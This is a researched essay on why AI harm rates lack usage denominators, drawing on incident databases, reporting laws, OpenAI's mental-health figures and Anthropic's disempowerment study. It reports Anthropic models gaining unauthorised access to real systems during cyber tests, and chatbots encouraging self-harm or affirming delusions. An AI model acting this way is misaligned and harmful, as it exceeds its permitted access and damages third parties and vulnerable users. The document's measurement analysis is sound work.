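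The AI-assisted decision looks like the best of the three denominators, since it counts the moments when AI could have changed a patient's care. Most electronic health records do not mark such decisions, but Santoro thinks better logging could fix this. Even then, the count would miss failures to alert. If the system should have warned of sepsis but didn't, the clinician had no recommendation to answer, so the log would contain neither the exposure nor the harm, whereas a count of encounters would include that patient.

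Even a clean rate would not show that AI caused the harms. Santoro treats causation as a separate problem that needs a controlled comparison with unassisted care, because doctors may, for example, consult the system more often about their sickest patients. The average can also hide differences in risk between groups of patients. In the invented hospital, the first-year rate of 1.2 per 1,000 decisions could consist of 45 harms in 45,000 decisions about insured patients and 15 in 5,000 about uninsured patients, whose rate would be three times as high. Santoro therefore wants denominators broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

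### Who holds the usage data

No single organisation holds all the data needed to calculate an AI harm rate. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that a firm built on another company's language model, the model's developer can count requests and the firm can count recommendations. Only the hospital knows which recommendations its doctors followed and what happened to the patients.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information investigators need to explain a failure by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. This includes activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used. Public databases usually lack the sensitive parts, such as the agent's written reasoning, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep these records and give them to investigators on request. The records would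 help explain individual incidents, but calculating a rate also requires a count of the uses in which nothing went wrong. Companies could release such a count with much less risk to privacy, since a monthly total of conversations reveals nothing about any one user.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given a denominator for one kind of incident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. A review of about 141,000 test runs found three incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this review missed a batch of affected transcripts, and that a wider review found another incident.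 The wider review covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about 2 per 100,000. Four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million, roughly 2,600 times lower, although the models behaved no better. A more informative denominator would be the number of runs in which a model was told to attack something and accidentally had internet access. The numerator also depends on how incidents are counted, because one of the four consists of four separate runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, so even a well-chosen rate from these tests would not apply to its customers.

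### What the reporting laws ask for

Governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents, but the main laws in Europe and the United States collect only the numerators of harm rates. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They have at most 15 days after learning of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The article does not require providers to report how many people used the system or how often. For AI in medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so it would provide few of the incident counts needed to calculate a harm rate for hospitals.

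The Act's rules on monitoring products after release come closer to usage data. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that these rules, and a related code of practice for general-purpose models, require providers to collect and analyse relevant data but prescribe no method. The incident reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

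Most of this has also been delayed. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) prepared companies for that date. Six days before it, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products as safety components. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

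The postponement may not have changed Article 73's formal start date. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS says the amendment postpones the provisions that define the legal framework for those systems. Few reports under Article 73 are therefore likely before December 2027.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues note that both apply to a handful of developers of the most advanced models, cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and require no public disclosure. Neither requires usage figures. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, report that SB 53 also creates a hotline for reports from the public. They list China and South Korea among the jurisdictions with reporting duties by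 November 2025. The Chinese rule requires companies to report illegal content, a much broader category than the American laws cover, but these reports also supply only the numerator of a harm rate.

Insurers could obtain usage data sooner than regulators. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers tie premiums to how much a customer uses AI and work with model providers to measure that use, much as some car insurers record driving. Insurers have a reason to want this data, since several large ones have asked regulators to let them limit their exposure to AI claims. But data gathered through private contracts would probably stay private, so outside researchers would still have to estimate use from what companies choose to announce.

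### A rate assembled from public figures

Mengesha and colleagues offer a procedure for making such estimates. It comes from a collaboration between the AI Incident Database and two research groups, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact, which Santoro was advising when he became aware of the denominator problem. The analyst starts by filling in a fixed form of question:

Among S that O, how many R per T?

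S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event to be counted and T the timeframe. In the main case study, S is conversations between American users and chatbots, and O limits these to conversations in which the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. R is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage such thoughts or acts, and T is a calendar year. The harm counted is therefore the chatbot's bad response, whether or not the user was later hurt.

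The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods and grades the evidence. Tier 1 is direct measurement, for example from a crash register. Tier 2 is a combination of proxy measures, and Tier 3 is a plausible range supplied by experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains (Tier 4). The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result.

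The chatbot estimate is Tier 2. From ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the United States, Mengesha and colleagues put American weekly users of all chatbots at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for users who have conversations about suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Next they needed the share of bad responses, which they took from OpenAI's tests of successive models: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. The annual totals are:

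2024: 2.4 million harmful conversations / 4 million = 0.60

2025: 4 million harmful conversations / 12 million = 0.33

Harm per exposure in 2025 was therefore about 0.56 of its 2024 level, even though harmful conversations rose by two-thirds.

This result depends far less on usage data than it seems to. The researchers calculated harmful conversations by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so dividing by exposure just returns the share they assumed, which was 60% for 2024. User numbers affect the 2025 rate only by determining how many conversations took place before and after OpenAI improved its models. Nearly all the evidence that chatbots became safer per use comes from OpenAI's tests of its own products, and the researchers applied those results to every competitor. OpenAI ran the tests on challenging conversations, so the shares are probably too high for ordinary ones.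 The trend would still hold if that error were equally large in both years.

Annual totals hide a rise and fall within 2025. Using the researchers' inputs, about 31,000 users a week had a harmful conversation in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%). By December 2025 there were seven times as many users, but the weekly figure was about 29,000. The average over 2025 was about 77,000 a week, so the weekly figure must have risen steeply until the summer and then fallen sharply. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

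They also searched the AI Incident Database for a minimum count of harms. It had two matching entries for 2024, which a language model judged to represent 2 harms, and 12 for 2025, which the model judged to represent between 10,014 and 110,025. Two composite entries account for almost the entire increase, and one of them summarises OpenAI's own statement about users with suicidal thoughts. The database therefore offers little independent support for the trend. The researchers' rule is to report no trend if either year has fewer than three full matches, so this search should not have produced one.

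### How confident the classification is

The last step of the procedure is to label the trend. When exposure is rising, the label is "Escalating" if harm per exposure is also rising and "Mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is falling, the label is "Concentrating" if harm per exposure is rising and "Receding" if it is also falling. The procedure labels the trend for chatbots and self-harm "Mitigating".

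Mengesha and colleagues simulate errors in all four estimates to show how firm a label is. They assume, with 95% confidence, that each harm figure is within a factor of two of the true value and each exposure figure within a factor of 1.5. The classifier gives a weight of 58.6% to Mitigating, 31.6% to Unclassifiable and 9.8% to Escalating. About 82% of the simulated cases fall under Mitigating before a final adjustment that penalises doubt about the direction of a trend. Under the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the change in harm per exposure runs from a factor of roughly 0.18 to 1.7, so the evidence is compatible with a substantial increase.

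The researchers say their error factors are rough guesses, and their simulation varies harm and exposure independently even though they derived one from the other. If they had overestimated the number of users by 30% in both years, the harm and exposure totals would both be 30% too high and the rate would not change. The uncertainty in the rate comes mainly from the shares of bad responses, which the simulation does not vary directly. The 58.6% is best read as a sign of moderate confidence, not a measured probability.

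### Harms that nobody could classify

Three other cases were left unclassified. For AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, even the direction of harm was unclear. In the records of the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Exposure would be the number of attempted attacks, including those that failed or went unnoticed, and no public source gives that number.

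The incident database suggested six wrongful arrests after mistaken facial-recognition matches in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues found a figure of about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over several years, but state and local police carry out most searches and nobody systematically counts theirs. The best available proxy for the number of searches was the share of jurisdictions that use the technology. It has the same weakness as counting employers that use hiring software, because a city where police run ten searches a year counts as much as one where they run ten thousand.

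Deepfake investment scams have a better numerator. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Old survey data suggest that only around 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or consumer bureau. No one knows how many people received a scam and ignored it, so there is no way to tell whether the scams became more effective or just more common.

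Cyberattacks and scams are especially hard to fit into a rate because they are deliberate. Mengesha and colleagues point out that their framework assumes risk builds up through recorded use, whereas attackers do not report their use. Access to AI companies' logs would help only in part, because a criminal can run an openly released model on a private computer, and a log of the request for a fake video would not show how many people later watched it. A police force, by contrast, could log every facial recognition search, so the obstacle to a rate for that harm is missing records, as Santoro would expect.

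### The incident-to-usage ratio

Trout and colleagues try to estimate a single trend for all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). They compare the growth of an incident index with the growth of a usage index from 2023 to 2025, so they do not have to state an absolute rate. The calculation comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where the lead author works, and is part of a report that urges insurers to cover AI agents.

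The incident index averages four series:

- relevant entries in the AI Incident Database
- lawsuits about generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's reports of content moderation, notices received under EU law and material referred to a child-protection body
- Anthropic's reports of banned accounts and similar referrals

The usage index averages monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models processed, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice, to balance the consumer figures. The company divided each series by its own 2023 value where one existed, so that both indices start at 1. By 2025 they had reached:

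incidents: 3.77

usage: 19.26

ratio: 3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196

Incidents per unit of use thus fell by just over 80% in two years. To test the result, Trout and colleagues recalculated it without each series in turn. The 2025 ratio ranged from 0.11 without ChatGPT's weekly users to 0.31 without the AI Incident Database. They then left out two series at a time. Across both tests, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose steeply in the one that omits the database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' disclosures. Trout and colleagues attribute the rise largely to missing company data for 2023.

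These tests show that no single series produces the decline, but they cannot detect a bias that several series share, such as a change in q, the share of harms that reach a record. If q fell from 5% to 1% while the true harm rate stayed constant, the ratio would fall by 80%. A decline in q is plausible, because human editors can write up only so many cases and journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention. People also file lawsuits months or years after the harm, so a surge in use lowers the ratio before the resulting suits arrive.

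The usage index may also overstate growth in exposure. Reasoning models can use many times more tokens to answer the same question, and Google's token count includes the AI text it adds to search results. But companies that invest in detection find more misuse, which raises the incident index. Trout and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate of the decline conservative.

One comparison takes both figures from OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. The composite ratio fell by an average of 56% a year. The OpenAI comparison covers only one year and partly reflects better detection, but it is closer to a real harm rate than the composite is. Its much smaller fall is a reason to distrust the 80% figure.

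Trout and colleagues call the result directional and descriptive, and note that three annual data points cannot establish a statistical trend. Their incident index combines actual harms, misuse that a company blocked, and allegations untested in court. The usage index leans towards consumers, although the report is mainly about businesses, which have reputational reasons to keep failures quiet. The evidence supports the claim that recorded incidents grew more slowly than use, but gives much weaker support to the claim that frontier AI became five times safer.

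### Why total harm can rise while the rate falls

Total harm is the harm rate multiplied by exposure, so it rises whenever exposure grows faster than the rate falls. If exposure triples, the rate must fall by two-thirds to keep total harm constant. The estimates by Mengesha and colleagues and Trout and colleagues all fall short of that point.

| Estimate | Total harm | Exposure | Fall in rate | Fall needed to hold the total steady |
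|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm, 2024–2025 | × 1.7 | × 3 | 44% | 67% |
| Driverless cars, 2024–2025 | × 1.9 | × 3.3 | 42% | 70% |
| Frontier AI incidents, 2023–2025 | × 3.8 | × 19.3 | 80% | 95% |

The driverless-car estimate by Mengesha and colleagues has the firmest numerator, with 537 federal incident reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the industry drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, partly by scaling up Waymo's published totals. On those figures, the rate fell from 9.4 incidents per million miles to about 5.5. The classifier puts a weight of 91% on Mitigating, which is probably too high, because the federal reporting order became narrower in June 2025 and some of the fall may come from minor scrapes that companies no longer had to report.

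Someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot needs to know the rate at which such conversations go wrong, which on these figures was lower in 2025 than in 2024. A health service planning for the consequences needs the total number that go wrong, which was higher in 2025. It can therefore be true both that a company is accurately advertising a lower rate and that a regulator is equally justified in worrying about the higher total.

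Total harm from AI can rise even as people become better off overall, if AI use replaces something more harmful. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis would have to subtract the harm AI prevents this way. In their chatbot figures, the extra 8 million conversations in 2025 came with 1.6 million extra bad responses. If everyone in those conversations would otherwise have sought support elsewhere, and more than 20% of them would have got an equally bad response there, total harm would have fallen. Usage logs don't record what those people would have done instead.

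Loss per use also depends on severity, because it equals incidents per use multiplied by the average loss per incident. With incidents per use down to 0.196 of their 2023 level, loss per use would still rise above its 2023 level if the average incident became more than 5.1 times as costly. Trout and colleagues don't estimate the average loss, but they think the worst losses are growing. They contrast an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025 and 2026.

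### Finding signals without a denominator

Drug regulators have long worked with incomplete exposure data. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, often without anyone knowing how many people took the drug. In the United States these reports go to MedWatch, which Wei and Heim cite in the full version of their paper as one system with different reporting formats for different groups. Analysts can search such reports for unusual patterns with the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

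PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to a particular side effect, and b is the number of all other reports about that drug. For all other drugs in the database combined, c is the number of reports of the same side effect and d is the number of all other reports. A common rule flags a drug and side effect for investigation if at least three reports link them, the PRR is at least 2, and a standard statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

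In an invented AI example, 30 of 200 reports about one companion chatbot concern self-harm, compared with 45 of 1,800 reports about other chatbots. The shares are 15% and 2.5%, which gives a PRR of 6. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many people used any of the chatbots, because exposure affects the top and bottom of each fraction equally and cancels out. However, the products compared must be similar. Adding thousands of reports about driverless cars, which hardly ever involve self-harm, to the comparison group would raise the PRR without revealing anything about the chatbot.

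The PRR compares shares of reports, so it can mislead about how often harm occurs. If the same chatbot then suffered a data breach that prompted 400 complaints about privacy, self-harm would make up 30 of 600 reports and the PRR would fall to 2, although the danger to users at risk of self-harm had not changed. A product that caused every kind of harm ten times as often as its rivals would have a PRR of 1 for each. Publicity also distorts the PRR, since a widely reported lawsuit over a suicide prompts other families to report the same product.

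A high proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is a reason to investigate, and researchers could calculate PRRs today from an incident database with consistent product names and harm types. A PRR cannot show whether the product caused the harm, how often the harm occurs or whether it is becoming more common. It also cannot compare the product with people, because a database of AI incidents contains no reports about the friends, helplines and counsellors users might otherwise have turned to.

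## The view that diffuse and informational harms do not fit a rate

More usage data will not produce a harm rate if the harm never takes the form of an event. Researchers who study AI incidents and chatbots keep running into this problem, and their work supports a more pessimistic view than Santoro's, which is that a rate needs discrete events to count and a bounded amount of exposure in which they could happen. Showing that AI made a difference, on this view, also requires an unexposed group to indicate how much harm would have occurred anyway. Driverless cars meet these conditions, with human drivers as the comparison group. A slow loss of judgement or a slight decline in public trust in the news arguably meets none of them.

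Few of these researchers reject rates altogether. The argument is most convincing when applied to particular harms, and it fails for different reasons in different cases.

### Harms that produce no event

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed a child or plausibly could have. Most came from the OECD monitor. The most common specific harm was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, while addiction or compulsive use had 79. Its list of harms also included desensitisation, which matched no incident.

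That zero is weak evidence that AI rarely desensitises children. Jiao and colleagues use "prevalence" to mean the share of reported incidents, and they warn that it differs systematically from how often harm occurs. Dependency and subtle persuasion build up in private and seldom lead to anything a journalist could report. One of their cases involves a fourteen-year-old who talked to a Character.AI chatbot for months before he died by suicide. The dataset records this as a single incident of loss of life. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single reply crossing a safety threshold. A child who became similarly dependent for months and then recovered would probably not appear in the data.

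*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, describes the same pattern in adults. A minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and others sleep badly or withdraw from people even though the chatbot wrote nothing overtly unsafe. An analyst could count messages, days or users, but would still have to decide when the harm began.

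Databases do not always count such cases individually. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. The OECD monitor recorded the whole study as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). The figure of 38 includes only cases that clinicians wrote down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told NR Times that far more cases had probably gone undetected, and that growing awareness among staff explained part of the rise in recorded cases (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*).

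### Harms to people who never used the system

Many people harmed by AI are not users, so usage data do not cover them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, classified the people harmed in 962 entries from the AI Incident Database. Members of the public, going about ordinary civic life that they could not opt out of, were harmed in 39% of entries and users in 35%, with some entries involving both. In 9.4% of entries, neither the developer nor the deployer is known, so there is no known company whose logs could supply exposure data. Four-fifths of these entries involve deepfakes.

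In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to make fake nude images of female classmates. Suppose the app's maker had published its usage figures. Making such an image of a classmate is itself a harm, so the harm rate for this kind of use would be close to 1 whether the app had ten users or ten million. That rate would not show how likely a girl was to become a victim.

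This is a good objection to a rate per use, but a rate per person may still be possible. Criminologists estimate burglary rates by asking households whether they have had a break-in, without knowing how many doors burglars tried. A survey could similarly ask pupils whether anyone had made a fake image of them. The same approach would help with scams, where attackers do not report their attempts. Surveys would miss victims who never find out, and some cases are hard to confirm. In the New Jersey school case that Richards and colleagues describe, students and staff reportedly saw fake nudes in private chats, but the police had recovered no images. A rate per person also cannot show whether a tool causes more harm because each use is more harmful or because more people use it.

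### When almost everyone is exposed

To work out how much harm AI adds, analysts need two rates:

added harm = harm rate among exposed people − harm rate among unexposed people

If everyone uses AI, there is no rate of harm among non-users to compare against. If nearly everyone does, the few who don't may be older, poorer or more cautious, and would have had a different rate anyway.

Harm can sometimes be measured even when nearly everyone is exposed. Everyone breathes polluted air and no death certificate identifies the particles responsible, but epidemiologists estimate the deaths by comparing places and periods with more and less pollution. Researchers could compare heavy and light chatbot users in the same way, or study uses that are still far from universal, such as seeking mental health advice. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data in which 22% of Americans aged 18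 to 21 use generative AI for this purpose. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* puts the available estimates from Germany, Britain and the United States at roughly 25% to 50%, although some cover the general population and others only people who already use chatbots.

Plenty of people don't ask chatbots for mental health advice, but those who do differ from them in ways that matter. The ages 18 to 21 are the peak years for the onset of psychosis. If 50 in every 100,000 people of that age developed psychosis in a year (an invented figure) and chatbots had no effect, about 11 of the 50 would still have been asking a chatbot for mental health advice, and their doctors could write alarming case reports about them.

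Illness may also drive people to chatbots. Karthik Sarma, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in the university's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that AI-associated psychosis is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence so far cannot establish cause. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and he does not think doctors need to wait for a rate.

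Comparison becomes much harder if the harm falls on a whole society. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues about gradual disempowerment, in which improving AI systems outcompete people in work and in producing culture. People then become less central to the economy and other institutions, and so have less power to keep those institutions in line with human values. *Who's in Charge?* adds an earlier stage, in which people working with AI outcompete people working without it. If what people and AI produce together departs from what those people value, important work could drift away from human values while people are still nominally doing it.

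In gradual disempowerment, no single conversation would be the harmful event, and someone who had never used AI could lose as much influence as a daily user. There is also no society without AI to serve as a control. Researchers could track how much paid work or published writing people produce without AI, but that would measure reliance, which may or may not reduce people's influence. The lack of a rate is not evidence that gradual disempowerment is happening, but it also means that sceptics cannot cite a low rate as evidence against it.

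### What OpenAI's prevalence figures measure

The mental health figures for ChatGPT are a useful test of the argument because OpenAI has the logs that outside researchers lack. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common three conditions were among users and messages. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used a figure of 800 million weekly users to convert the user shares into numbers of people.

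| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. Both can be right, because they are related as follows:

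message share / user share = relative activity × share of those users' messages with signs

Relative activity is the number of messages these users send, divided by the average for all users. The left-hand side is 0.01 / 0.07, or about 0.14. If users with signs of psychosis are as active as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows those signs. If they are ten times as active, about one in seventy does. The published figures fit both cases. The suicide figures are even harder to relate, because the message share includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking while the user share counts only explicit signs of planning or intent.

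The choice of period matters even more. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would equal the weekly share of 0.07%, but if different people did so each week, it would be about 3.6% of a stable user base. OpenAI gives no yearly figure, so the true number could be anywhere in this fifty-fold range.

Figures in different units can easily seem to agree. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched records from an American medical centre for December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened psychosis, or 0.013% of 215,712 people receiving mental health care. They write that this "converges with" OpenAI's figures. It is close to OpenAI's 0.01%, but that is a share of messages, not of patients. The Danish study's 38 patients are 0.07%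 of its total, which matches OpenAI's share of weekly users equally well, but that match is no more meaningful.

The denominator in the American study also includes patients who may never have used a chatbot. Among the patients with psychotic disorders, the researchers found only 45 with documented chatbot use, and 28 of them were the harmful cases. Dividing by those 45 gives 62%, almost 4,800 times the published figure. That is surely far too high, since clinicians have little reason to record harmless uses, such as asking ChatGPT for a recipe. The true rate among patients who use chatbots lies between the published figure and 62%, and there is too little information in the records to narrow that range much.

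### The missing baseline and Adler's criticism

OpenAI's figures count people who show signs of a condition, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. The company notes that emotional distress exists in every society, so a large user base will include some people in distress. Nobody appears to have a matched baseline, which would be the share of people of the same ages and countries who express the same thoughts in a given week without using a chatbot.

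Platformer compares OpenAI's figures with a US survey estimate that 12.6% of people aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a year instead of a week, one young age group in one country, and thoughts instead of explicit planning or intent. People also disclose more in an anonymous survey than when they ask a chatbot for help with homework. The comparison therefore cannot show that ChatGPT users are less suicidal than other people. Even a matched baseline would not show whether the chatbot causes distress or distressed people are more likely to use it.

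The figures for ChatGPT's responses are closer to a measure of harm. OpenAI estimates that an update reduced undesirable responses in real conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%. It does not publish the rate before or after the update, so the fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI does publish rates for its tests. In one, for example, 91% of responses met the company's standard, up from 77%. But the tests are deliberately difficult, like those behind the self-harm estimate by Mengesha and colleagues, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that their error rates do not represent average use.

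Experts also disagree about what should count as an error. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether responses were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. That disagreement would affect an error rate even if every conversation could be reviewed.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, made a different complaint in a *New York Times* essay. He called the figures a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI gave them "without comparison to rates from the past few months", Tangermann reports in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*. Without earlier figures, readers can't tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking, and a company that chooses when to publish can wait for a month when its figures look good. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes an earlier warning from Adler that AI companies are more inclined to publish material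 that reflects well on them.

Adler is right that one set of figures cannot show progress. A series of figures would also need careful interpretation because the mix of users changes. Raicu cites OpenAI's statement that by May 2025 ChatGPT adoption was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. OpenAI also warns that later measurements may not be comparable because its methods may change. The best remedy would be to run each new detector on a preserved sample of old conversations.

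Platformer hoped for updated data within six months or a year. More than a year later, OpenAI does not appear to have published any, and Bergson and colleagues were still citing the October 2025 figures in October 2026.

### Why rare conditions are hard to count

OpenAI warns in a footnote that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same arithmetic applies to a detector that searches conversations for signs of psychosis.

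Suppose 0.07% of a million users really show such signs. Let the detector have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it finds 90% of true cases, and a specificity of 99.9%, meaning that it correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else. Then:

true cases flagged: 700 × 0.9 = 630

other users flagged: 999,300 × 0.001 ≈ 999

share of users flagged: 1,629 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.16%

share of flags that are correct: 630 / 1,629 ≈ 39%

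The detector makes the condition look more than twice as common as it is, and most of the people it flags do not have it. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Here the false positive rate is 0.1%, and the formula recovers 0.07%. But the correction is very sensitive to that rate. If the analyst assumes 0.1%, the corrected estimate falls to 0.014% when the real false positive rate is 0.05% and rises to 0.13% when it is 0.15%. An error of 0.05 percentage points can therefore make the condition seem one-fifth as common as it is, or nearly twice as common.

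Measuring the false positive rate to within 10% of its value would require about 380 false positives, which would mean checking the conversations of some 380,000 users who do not have the condition. OpenAI's announcement gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its detector. The percentages it reports could be good estimates, but outsiders cannot calculate their margin of error.

### Potential harm in 1.5 million conversations

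Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, came closest to a rate for informational harm. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of risk:

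- reality distortion, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs
- value judgement distortion, where the user hands moral judgements to the AI
- action distortion, where the user lets the AI make or carry out decisions that depend on personal values

Severe reality distortion potential, such as an AI confirming a user's belief in a government plot, was the most common severe risk, at 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The other two risks were rarer but still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

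The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with about 5% for society and culture and for health and wellness. For software development, which made up around 40% of use, the rate was under 1%. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how much of the product's use is software development.

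These are rates of potential harm. Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered when they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows a person's values. If a user asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship and replies "perfect", the message may express what the user wanted, or the user may regret it for years. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential for harm to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk of harm even when the doctor uses it well.

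They also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user who acted on a false belief or expressed regret. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%, but none for value judgements. They consider these figures likely lower bounds, since people may never notice the harm or return to the chatbot to mention it. That is plausible, though it assumes missed cases outnumber false positives. Limiting the search to conversations already rated moderate or severe should have kept false positives down.

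The ratings are less precise than their narrow intervals suggest. The model's rating was within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time. But moderate and severe are only one level apart, so a rater could meet this standard and still badly miscount the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the results as high-precision estimates.

User complaints would not fill the gap. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and for those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was below average only where there were signs of actual harm to users' value judgements or actions, and those signs often included regret. People whose beliefs a chatbot distorts may therefore be among its most satisfied users, which strongly supports the view that informational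 harms go unreported.

In the rated sample of more than 500,000 interactions, moderate and severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise appeared within the high-risk subjects too, so a change of subjects cannot explain all of it. But the denominator is conversations that users chose to rate. If 50 of 1,000 ratings concern risky conversations and 200 are complaints about basic errors, a better model that eliminates those errors and the complaints about them would raise the risky share from 5% to 6.25%, with no change in the risky conversations. Sharma and colleagues list this among several possible explanations and do not choose between them.

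The study shows that researchers can calculate a rate related to informational harm by defining a risky pattern, counting how often it occurs and dividing by the number of conversations. They cannot yet turn the result into a rate of harm, or compare it with how often friends take sides and confirm each other's suspicions.

### The rates that social media platforms publish

Defenders of rates can point out that social media companies have published figures for informational harm for years. Meta estimates the prevalence of content that breaks its rules as a share of all views. Its first figure for hate speech on Facebook, covering the third quarter of 2020, was 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. YouTube's equivalent, the violative view rate, was 16 to 18 views in every 10,000 in the last quarter of 2020.

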